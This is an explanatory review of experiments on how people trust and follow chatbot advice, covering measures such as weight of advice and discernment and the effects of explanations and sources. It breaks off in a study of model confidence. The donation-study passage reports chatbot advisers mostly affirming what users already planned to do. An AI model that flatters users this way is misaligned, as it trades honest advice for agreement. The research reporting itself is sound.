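# Trust in large language model advice outside healthcare: what the experiments show and whether it carries over to medicine

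## How experiments measure trust in a chatbot's advice

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. People ask chatbots for advice about legal problems, money, health, relationships and other matters, and they follow only some of it. Psychologists and computer scientists study how well people choose which advice to follow, mostly using tasks with a known right answer, such as quiz questions, logic puzzles or price estimates. Patients and doctors face the same choice with more at stake, so it matters whether the results apply to them too. Judging that requires knowing what the experiments measured, because researchers use "trust" to mean more than one thing.

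### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards an adviser, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to rate their agreement with four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. Surveys also use ratings. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 63% to 70% of respondents trusted LLMs at least somewhat for information about elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, compared with 38% for personal relationships.

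Reliance is how far a person follows advice, which may not match how much they trust the adviser. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer, who may follow the advice of an adviser they distrust because it seems the best option available, or turn down a particular recommendation from an adviser they generally trust.

Experiments have found both kinds of gap. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot nearly one standard deviation more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92). Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40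 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The similar donations are not that surprising, because the chatbots and humans recommended almost the same amounts when they named one. Still, the ratings alone would have suggested that the chatbot had more influence than it did.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found low ratings alongside high reliance. In one condition of their first experiment, an LLM argued for the wrong answer in four conversations running, and participants learned the correct answer after each. In a fifth conversation, 61% of them still ended up with the answer the LLM had argued for. Afterwards they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, and the average was 2.5 out of 7. (The fifth question was one they had felt unsure about. The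 researchers estimated that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance, so persuasion explains only part of the 61%.)

Ratings give some indication of how people behave. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it, which leaves more than 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI in the right cases. Researchers have to observe people's behaviour to measure that.

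### One trial, step by step

Experiments usually measure trust with the judge-advisor design, in which a person answers a question, receives advice, and may then change the answer. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits the design to the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley, who wanted to study how people consult one another. Researchers now put an AI system in the advisor's place.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran such an experiment with 400 online participants. One of their tasks was the old fairground game of guessing how many beans are in a jar. A trial went like this:

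1. The participant looks at photographs of a glass jar, which in fact holds 403 chickpeas, types in an estimate, and rates their confidence in it from 1 to 5.
2. The next screen shows advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model: a suggested number, with the reasoning behind it. The experimenters had prepared five versions of the advice, from far too low to far too high, and a random draw decided which one appeared.
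3. The participant answers the same question again, with the old estimate or a new one, and rates their confidence again.
4. An estimate within 10% of the true count earns a small bonus, before the advice and again after it.

Researchers ask for a first answer before showing the AI's advice because otherwise they could not tell whether the advice changed the mind of someone who ends up agreeing with it. Bo and colleagues add that paid online participants have little stake in a question about a jar of chickpeas, and may simply copy the advice if they see it at once, which inflates reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected a first answer.

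There are also arguments against the two-stage design. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real decisions, people see the AI's suggestion from the start, so they give no independent first answer. Committing to an answer may also make people less willing to change it. A two-stage experiment may therefore understate how much people rely on advice in ordinary use, and a one-stage experiment may overstate it.

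### Following right advice and following wrong advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the follow rate, the share of cases in which the final answer matches the advice. On its own, it is a poor measure of how well people choose which advice to follow. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on seven out of ten questions and a person who follows its advice on seven. If those are the same seven questions, and each question has two possible answers, the person gets all ten right. If the person follows all three wrong suggestions and rejects three right ones, the score is 40%.

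Researchers therefore separate cases where the advice was correct from cases where it was wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Discernment is the percentage of correct advice a person follows minus the percentage of wrong advice they follow. Someone who follows 80% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice has a discernment of zero.

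In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) shows why the split matters. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable and showed them an AI verdict that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the verdict, while another also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details, with explanations.

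| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate, right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Follow rate, wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Discernment | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People who saw the fuller display agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Because the AI was usually right, their accuracy rose by five points, but their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice barely changed.

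Relying too little on advice also leads to worse results. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) reports two experiments with 89 participants and seven artificial advisers of varying quality. Participants gave their own judgement too much weight. They fell furthest short of the best possible result with the best advisers, and the difficulty persisted even when the researchers told them how good each adviser was.

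### Weight of advice

With numerical answers people can go part of the way, so researchers measure how far they move:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant first guesses 300 chickpeas, the AI suggests 500, and the participant settles on 360. The participant has moved 60 of the 200 between the first guess and the AI's suggestion, so the weight of advice is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3. It would be 0 if the participant had stayed at 300 and 1 if they had adopted 500.

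*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the typical average in judge-advisor studies at 0.3, meaning that people usually favour their own view. It also warns against reading too much into the average. The mean is 0.3 whether ten people each move 30% of the way towards the advice or seven ignore it and three adopt it outright. In the jar experiment, the values did cluster towards the two ends. Participants moved at least slightly towards the advice in 79.7% of trials, more than halfway in 60.7%, and practically all the way in 32.7%.

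The formula can also give extreme values when the first answer and the advice are close, because the divisor is then tiny. One of Bo and colleagues' participants guessed 600, saw advice of 544, and finished at 4,480, for a weight of −69.3. The researchers discarded weights below −5 or above 5. Weight of advice also measures only how far an answer moves, and moving towards wrong advice can still improve an answer. If the jar holds 403 chickpeas and someone first guesses 200, advice of 300 is wrong but still worth moving towards.

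### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

For questions with a fixed set of answers, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the cases where advice could change the outcome. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and an ideal decision-maker would score 1 on each.

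Here is an invented participant who answers 40 two-choice questions:

| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Right | Right | 18 | – | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | – | 4 |

RAIR is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, and RSR is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Both measures exclude the bottom two rows, because when the person and the AI already agree, keeping one's answer is the same as following the advice. The ordinary follow rate includes them. This participant ends up with the AI's answer on 24 of the 28 questions where the AI was right, a follow rate of 86%, but had the right answer to 18 of those 24 before the AI gave any advice.

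RAIR and RSR need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures by asking participants to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Among people who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because a person who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would score about 30% and 70%. Random switching always produces scores that add up to 100%, so only a higher sum is evidence that people can tell good advice from bad. Physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) scored 64.3% and 64.6%, a sum of 128.9%. Even a sum well above 100% does not prove that people weighed the advice itself, because someone who switches whenever they feel unsure will tend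 to switch more often when their first answer is wrong.

### Why more reliance can leave accuracy unchanged

Take a two-choice task in which the AI is right with probability *a*. Call the follow rate for right advice *r* and the follow rate for wrong advice *w*. A person ends up correct by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so

accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

Now suppose that something, perhaps a friendlier tone, raises both follow rates by the same amount *d*. The extra following of right advice adds *a* × *d* to accuracy. The extra following of wrong advice subtracts (1 − *a*) × *d*. The net change is

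*ad* − (1 − *a*)*d* = *d*(2*a* − 1)

With *d* = 0.1, that is, ten percentage points more following of every kind:

| AI is right with probability *a* | Calculation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 × 0.4 | +4 points |
| 0.5 | 0.1 × 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 × (−0.4) | −4 points |

In the top row, the AI is right on 70 of 100 questions. The person gains 7 correct answers on those questions and loses 3 on the 30 where the AI is wrong. The person behaves the same way in all three rows, and only the AI's accuracy differs. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the same relationship for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. They consider only AI systems that beat chance, but the algebra also holds when the AI's accuracy is below 50%.

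The equation can also be rearranged to show what discernment contributes. If *F* is the overall follow rate and *D* is discernment, then

accuracy = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *F* + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × *D*

In the used-car experiment, the overall follow rate rose by about 9.3 points. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, that increase alone raised accuracy by about 4.6 points, while the slight rise in discernment added less than half a point. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates, in more general terms, what people lose by following an AI at the wrong overall rate from what they lose by failing to tell one case from another.

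Jones and colleagues' first experiment is similar to the middle row of the table. In the last conversation, the LLM always argued against the participant's first answer, and it was right about half the time. Across all conditions, 79% of participants switched to the answer it argued for. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

Their confidence, however, rose from an average of 21% to 76%, on a scale from 0% (entirely unsure) to 100% (certain), even though their answers were no better than before. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who feels 80% sure about each of ten answers gets about eight of them right. Bo and colleagues also found poor calibration in some conditions, where confidence rose more after people had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had chosen well.

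### Why experimenters make the advice wrong on purpose

If an AI is right 95% of the time, a participant who checks every suggestion will behave almost exactly like one who checks nothing. They differ only when the advice is wrong, which happens about once in a 20-question experiment. So experimenters choose the error rate themselves. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that classified 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they picked the reviews so that each participant saw it fail on half. Bo and colleagues used good and bad advice equally often. About a third of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review simulated the AI instead of using a real system. A few experiments give advice that is wrong almost every time.

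Keeping the AI equally accurate in every condition also means that any difference in the results must come from how people used it. At exactly 50% accuracy, the term 2*a* − 1 is zero, so people can't improve their accuracy by following the advice blindly, only by telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

Experiments that plant wrong advice cannot show how often current models mislead real users. If participants follow 60% of wrong advice and half of all advice is wrong, they are misled on 30% of questions. If one suggestion in twenty is wrong, the figure is 3%. Researchers cannot simply substitute a real model's error rate into this calculation, because the 60% may also change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on poor ones. A planted error may also be easier or harder to spot than one a model makes on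 its own. Participants who follow a planted error have not necessarily reasoned badly, because following advice is reasonable for someone who cannot check it and knows from experience that chatbots are usually right.

Records of real conversations fill only part of this gap. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time, and otherwise carried on. But users who carried on may have believed the answer, looked it up elsewhere or ignored it. Biswas and Lin also did not test whether the answers were true.

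## Whether people follow advice less when it comes from an AI

Experimenters can give participants the same advice but tell some that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Any difference in how far they follow it must then come from the label. Researchers made such comparisons well before chatbots existed, and their two best-known findings seem to contradict each other.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

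Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that, across six experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The experiments used the judge-advisor design, and the tasks called for numerical answers, such as estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph.

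Both findings can be true, because the two teams measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between two forecasters after they had seen one of them fail. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates towards those of a source whose record they had not seen. The same person could reject an algorithm when choosing an adviser but still use its numbers when shown them. These older algorithms also gave only figures, whereas an LLM can give reasons that people can judge, so neither finding is enough to establish how people treat a chatbot.

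### Preferring a human and following the AI anyway

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, ran three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, comparing whose advice people said they preferred with how much they used the advice they got. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most said a human. They then studied some investments, with real money to win or lose, and provisionally decided how much to invest. A randomly assigned adviser, human or AI, recommended an amount, and participants could change their decision. In all three experiments, they took the AI's advice into account about as much as the human's.

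Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, had already presented two experiments of this kind, probably two of the same three. The first had 138 participants playing 32 rounds each, and the second had 578 playing 26. In the first, the average weight of advice was 0.43, somewhat above the 0.3 typical of judge-advisor studies, and it did not differ between human and AI advice. The preference for humans was milder than "most people chose a human" suggests. It averaged 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human), with 50 meaning indifference. The second experiment replicated these results.

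Antipov's conclusion that even opponents of AI follow its financial advice about as much as a person's may be too strong. In the 2023 results, people who strongly preferred either human or AI advisers followed advice from their preferred kind more. These differences don't show in the average because most participants had weaker views. However, in the one experiment of the three that looked at trust separately, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser but no less likely to be influenced by the AI's advice. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation looks sensible. The experiments did not test whether the recommendations were any good, so they can't show whether people were right to treat the two advisers alike.

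In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) reported that people followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more than those from a financial professional. The three experiments had 1,176 participants and involved real money.

Other studies of financial advice found a preference for human input. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study of 3,600 people in the United States who saw forecasts for the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, AI systems or the two combined. They preferred human expertise. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to give its customers investment advice from either an AI alone or an AI and a human together. The advice appealed more to customers when a human was involved. Using real bank customers strengthens the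 study, but it did not compare AI advice with advice from a human alone. Customers may value a banker's check on the AI's output without giving the AI's advice less weight than a banker's own. It is also unclear whether either study tested LLMs.

Judging by the investment experiments, many people would probably rather get advice from a human, but there is little reason to expect people to discount an AI's advice once they receive it.

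### Asking about the adviser or about the advice

People can respond quite differently when asked about an adviser than when asked about a piece of advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, answer twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample so that its style would be similar. They then randomly assigned 658 people to three groups, showed each person five dilemmas, and analysed the responses of 642.

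| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | The adviser they would prefer, a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with sources named | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, without sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

The second and third groups read the same answers to the same question, so the gap between them measures the effect of the label. That gap is 6.9 percentage points, which is statistically significant but much smaller than one would expect from the first group's answers. Usefulness ratings showed a similar pattern. When the sources were named, Appiah's answers scored 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale. When they were not, GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

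The AI's share was 19.4 points higher in the second group than in the first. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to people seeing how good the AI's advice was. But they acknowledge that the first group chose an adviser while the second chose an answer, which may account for some of the difference. The experiment cannot show how much. It would have been better to ask both groups the same question, such as whose advice they would follow.

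Participants showed some sign of responding to what they read. On four of the twenty dilemmas, the AI did worse once they had seen its answer. These tended to be less emotional cases, such as whether to move beach gear that someone had left unattended. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

Nobody in this experiment had to act on the advice, so it measures preference rather than reliance. There was also no known right answer against which to judge the choices. The same is true of much research on moral advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* covers four studies with 2,604 participants, who were clearly averse to AI moral advisers. Even when they agreed with the AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. People may not behave as they predict, however. In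 *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than LLMs but were equally persuaded by both.

People may not rate advice lower for coming from an AI when they are asked only about the answer itself. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them. They did not systematically favour the human answers, even though some of the questions were matters of opinion, where such a preference might be expected.

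### The kind of task and the kind of human

How much people prefer human advice depends on the topic. In the first study of *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 participants rated their preference on ten topics from 0 (AI advice) to 100 (human advice), and the average was 62.87. They preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships, and on average preferred AI only for technology and software (46.08). MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, with a compatible finding. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and did not think the decision needed to be tailored to them. Otherwise, they preferred a human.

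Such results explain much about whom people want to ask, but less about whose advice they follow. If the type of task governed advice-taking in the same way, LLMs should be among their least persuasive on moral dilemmas, but Landes and colleagues found no such disadvantage.

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment on students' behaviour in a task with a right answer. The students read fake news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and estimated what proportion of each article a human had written. They then saw another estimate, either from ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or from a fellow participant, and could revise their own.

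In Fu and Hanaki's experiment, students relied more on ChatGPT than on their peers, as measured by weight of advice. This may not be algorithm appreciation, because the advice differed as well as the label. Students saw the estimates that ChatGPT and the peers had actually made. ChatGPT's were better, and students who received them improved more. The two sources also differed in how far their advice lay from a student's first answer, and that distance affected how students responded. When it was large, they were more likely to change their answer, but those who did moved a smaller share of the way toward the advice. An experiment that put both labels on the same estimates would isolate the effect of the label.

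Relying on ChatGPT here was also quite sensible. Fu and Hanaki cite a review of 56 studies that found people were 52% accurate at spotting AI-generated text, about the same as chance. A student who knows how hard the task is has little reason to defer to another student.

In a further experiment, Fu and Hanaki added linguists as advisers. Students relied on the linguists more than on peers. Reliance on the linguists was lower than reliance on ChatGPT in the main experiment, but higher than reliance on ChatGPT in the later one. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI text had changed between the two experiments.

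Whether people follow an AI less than a human depends partly on which human the experimenters picked. Fu and Hanaki mainly compared AI with fellow students, while Meincke and colleagues compared it with a professional ethicist who had a newspaper column. People could follow an AI more than a fellow student but less than an ethicist, even if their view of AI were the same in both studies. The choice of human cannot explain all the results, though, because Merkle's participants followed ChatGPT more than a financial professional.

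People may also assume that an AI is surer of itself than a person is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which participants watched other agents make choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and guessed how confident each agent was. The human and artificial agents performed identically, yet participants judged the artificial ones more confident. The effect was smaller when the task was to categorise emotions, and it depended on what participants already believed about the agents' abilities. The artificial agents were described as robots or computer algorithms and could not express doubt in words, so the effect might not extend to a chatbot that says it is unsure.

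### Advice that matches what people would have done anyway

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants trusted the chatbot more than the human advisers, but the chatbot had no detectable effect on what they gave. This mismatch is the opposite of the one in the investment studies. The advice gave people very little reason to change their plans, so the result doesn't show that trust in a chatbot has no effect on behaviour.

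When the chatbot suggested how much of a possible £97 to donate, its suggestions averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. People who received no advice gave an average of £30.40. If someone planning to give £30.40 heard the chatbot's average suggestion and moved 30% of the way towards it, as people typically do in judge-advisor experiments, their donation would rise by £1.90. The chatbot named an amount in only 63.9% of conversations, so the average rise across the group would be nearer £1.20. The experiment could not have detected an effect of that size, because it had about 150 people in each condition and a margin of error of roughly £4 either way on each group's average.

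The chatbot's moderation is surprising, because the same model gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to it directly. In conversation, it tended to go along with the user. The researchers counted 87% of the chatbot advisers as affirming what the participant was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Both kinds of adviser almost never challenged the participant outright.

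Agreement of this kind could produce high ratings without changing behaviour, because people tend to like an adviser who approves of their plan, and then they carry out the plan. Participants who thought their adviser had agreed with them and reassured them also rated that adviser as less manipulative, whether it was a chatbot or a person. The strongest predictor of the final donation was the amount the participant had named before the conversation.

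The ratings are not good evidence that people like AI as such, either. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers. It also gave more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often. The human advisers were ordinary participants told to advise a stranger. A person who gave equally detailed advice might have earned the same ratings.

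Everyone who talked to the chatbot knew it was one, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed the label saying so. Excluding the doubters did not change the main results.

The experiment also doesn't prove that the chatbot had no influence. The researchers calculated that the donations were about five times as likely if human and chatbot advice had equal effects as if their effects differed. When they compared chatbot advice with no advice, the ratio was only about 2.4, which is weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect. People who had talked to it gave £4.60 less on average than those who had talked to nobody, even though the amounts it suggested were higher. That difference may well be chance, but it would take a larger experiment to find out. A better test of influence would also have the advisers recommend something participants were not already inclined to do.

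### Crediting a chatbot with intelligence or with a mind

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether people who think a chatbot is conscious or has feelings are more willing to follow its advice. They asked 410 people in the United States 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they were told was ChatGPT's choice and could switch. They also rated, from 1 to 100, how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how capable of each of 20 mental states. Half of these concerned intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and half concerned experience, such as fear and happiness.

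Most participants credited ChatGPT with a fair amount of intelligence (an average of 59 out of 100) and very little experience (an average of 12). Forty-three percent gave it the lowest possible rating for consciousness. Participants who rated its intelligence higher were considerably more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more experience were slightly less likely to do so.

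People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more. The correlation between how conscious people thought it was and how much they followed its advice was close to zero (−0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive link.

Here too, the wording of the question mattered. Trust in ChatGPT's advice on the countries task correlated at 0.58 with how often people took the advice, while trust in its advice in general correlated at 0.41. The correlation may be stronger for the narrower question partly because participants answered it at the end of the experiment, when they could look back at how often they had switched.

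These correlations cannot show that believing a chatbot is intelligent makes people follow its advice, because something else, such as regular use of chatbots, might encourage both. No group received the same advice labelled as coming from a human, so the experiment also does not show whether the name "ChatGPT" raised or lowered reliance.

The advice did not actually come from ChatGPT. Colombatto and colleagues took it from earlier participants' answers so that they could control its accuracy. It was right 62.5% of the time, and the new participants were right 62.7% of the time before they saw it. When the two disagreed, each was therefore right in about half the cases. Participants switched to the advised answer in 58.3% of disagreements, and their final accuracy was 63.1%, almost the same as before.

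## Explanations, their length and the confidence they express

The advice in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment was just the name of a country. A real chatbot would normally add reasons, which should help people spot wrong answers, although an LLM can also write fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls any such supporting text an explanation, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

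### Adding an explanation to a bare answer

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Each person had three questions to answer, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, of which participants agreed with it in 9, and it gave no answer in the remaining case. Participants were about as confident after accepting a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) as after accepting a right one (5.97).

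The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. Participants still gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. The reasons they gave for believing or doubting ChatGPT included its explanations, its sources and any contradictions they had noticed.

In a controlled experiment that followed, 308 people each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictitious LLM. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers and explanations with GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong, and to get explanations for those, the researchers asked GPT-4o why the wrong answer was correct. Responses included an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

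| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate, right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Follow rate, wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discernment | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Participants' accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. On these questions, the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. Participants also didn't answer the questions themselves before seeing Theta's answer, so the follow rates include people who would have agreed with it anyway.

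Participants followed right answers 11.0 percentage points more often when Theta added an explanation, and wrong answers 4.6 points more often. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so it does not clearly show that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated the quality of the justification almost the same when the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) as when it was wrong (5.51). Explanations also made them more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% wanted to ask one after an answer without an explanation, compared with 27.6% after an answer with one.

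Kim and colleagues chose questions that people could not easily answer themselves, which is when an explanation matters most. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did much the same with a newer model, DeepSeek-R1, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed 125 high school graduates the model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to judge which.

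| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces (the text a model generates while working towards an answer) and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But their own figures are more favourable to explanations, since the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. However, there were only 25 people in each group, so each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments. Differences of several points could easily be chance, as could the apparent advantage of giving arguments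 on both sides.

*Explaining Too Much?* reports a larger experiment, in which 559 people solved ten reasoning problems in the style of a law school admission test. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer trusted it more than those who saw the answer alone, but they did no better on the problems. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer related questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

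Explanations do not always make people more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.70 and 5.78 with two different kinds of explanation. Without an explanation, these participants were already more confident than Kim and colleagues' participants, who averaged less than 5, so there was less room for explanations to raise their confidence.

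### Sources and contradictions

Sources were more useful than explanations in the Theta experiment. On their own, they raised the rate at which people followed right answers by 6.2 points and lowered the rate for wrong answers by 10.0 points.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to do so.

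*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* found that people trusted a chatbot's responses more when they came with citations, even random ones. Participants trusted the responses less when they checked the citations. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but a chatbot's links may not.

Whether chatbots should give explanations as well as sources depends on how accurate they are. In Kim and colleagues' results, adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If people's follow rates stayed the same, adding explanations would improve overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would score 74.2% with both and 69.2% with sources alone.

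Explanations can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, while none of its explanations for right answers did. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The reduction is worthwhile, but people still usually accepted an answer that the explanation disproved. The comparison also rests on just three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

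Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted such errors. They showed each of 800 people an AI's moral verdict on a scene, along with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with an inserted contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, 39.4% of those with a necessary step removed, and 15.5% of sound explanations. A missing step is evidently much harder to notice than a contradiction. The question probably made participants look harder, so people simply reading a chatbot's response may miss more errors.

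### What the model's confidence shows and what readers believe

An LLM's explanation may sound equally confident whether its answer is right or wrong, but the probabilities the model calculates while answering often differ between the two cases. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader.

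There were two sets of questions. The first was multiple-choice, from MMLU, a standard test that covers high school to professional subjects. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and PaLM 2, a Google model of the same period, each answered 350 of these. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, answered the second set, which was 336 short-answer trivia questions.

The researchers obtained each model's confidence as follows:

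1. For a multiple-choice question, they read off the probabilities the model gave to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its next piece of text, and rescaled them to add up to 1. The option with the highest probability was the model's answer, and that probability was its confidence.
2. For a trivia question, they let the model answer, then asked it in a second prompt whether that answer was true or false. The probability of "true" was its confidence.

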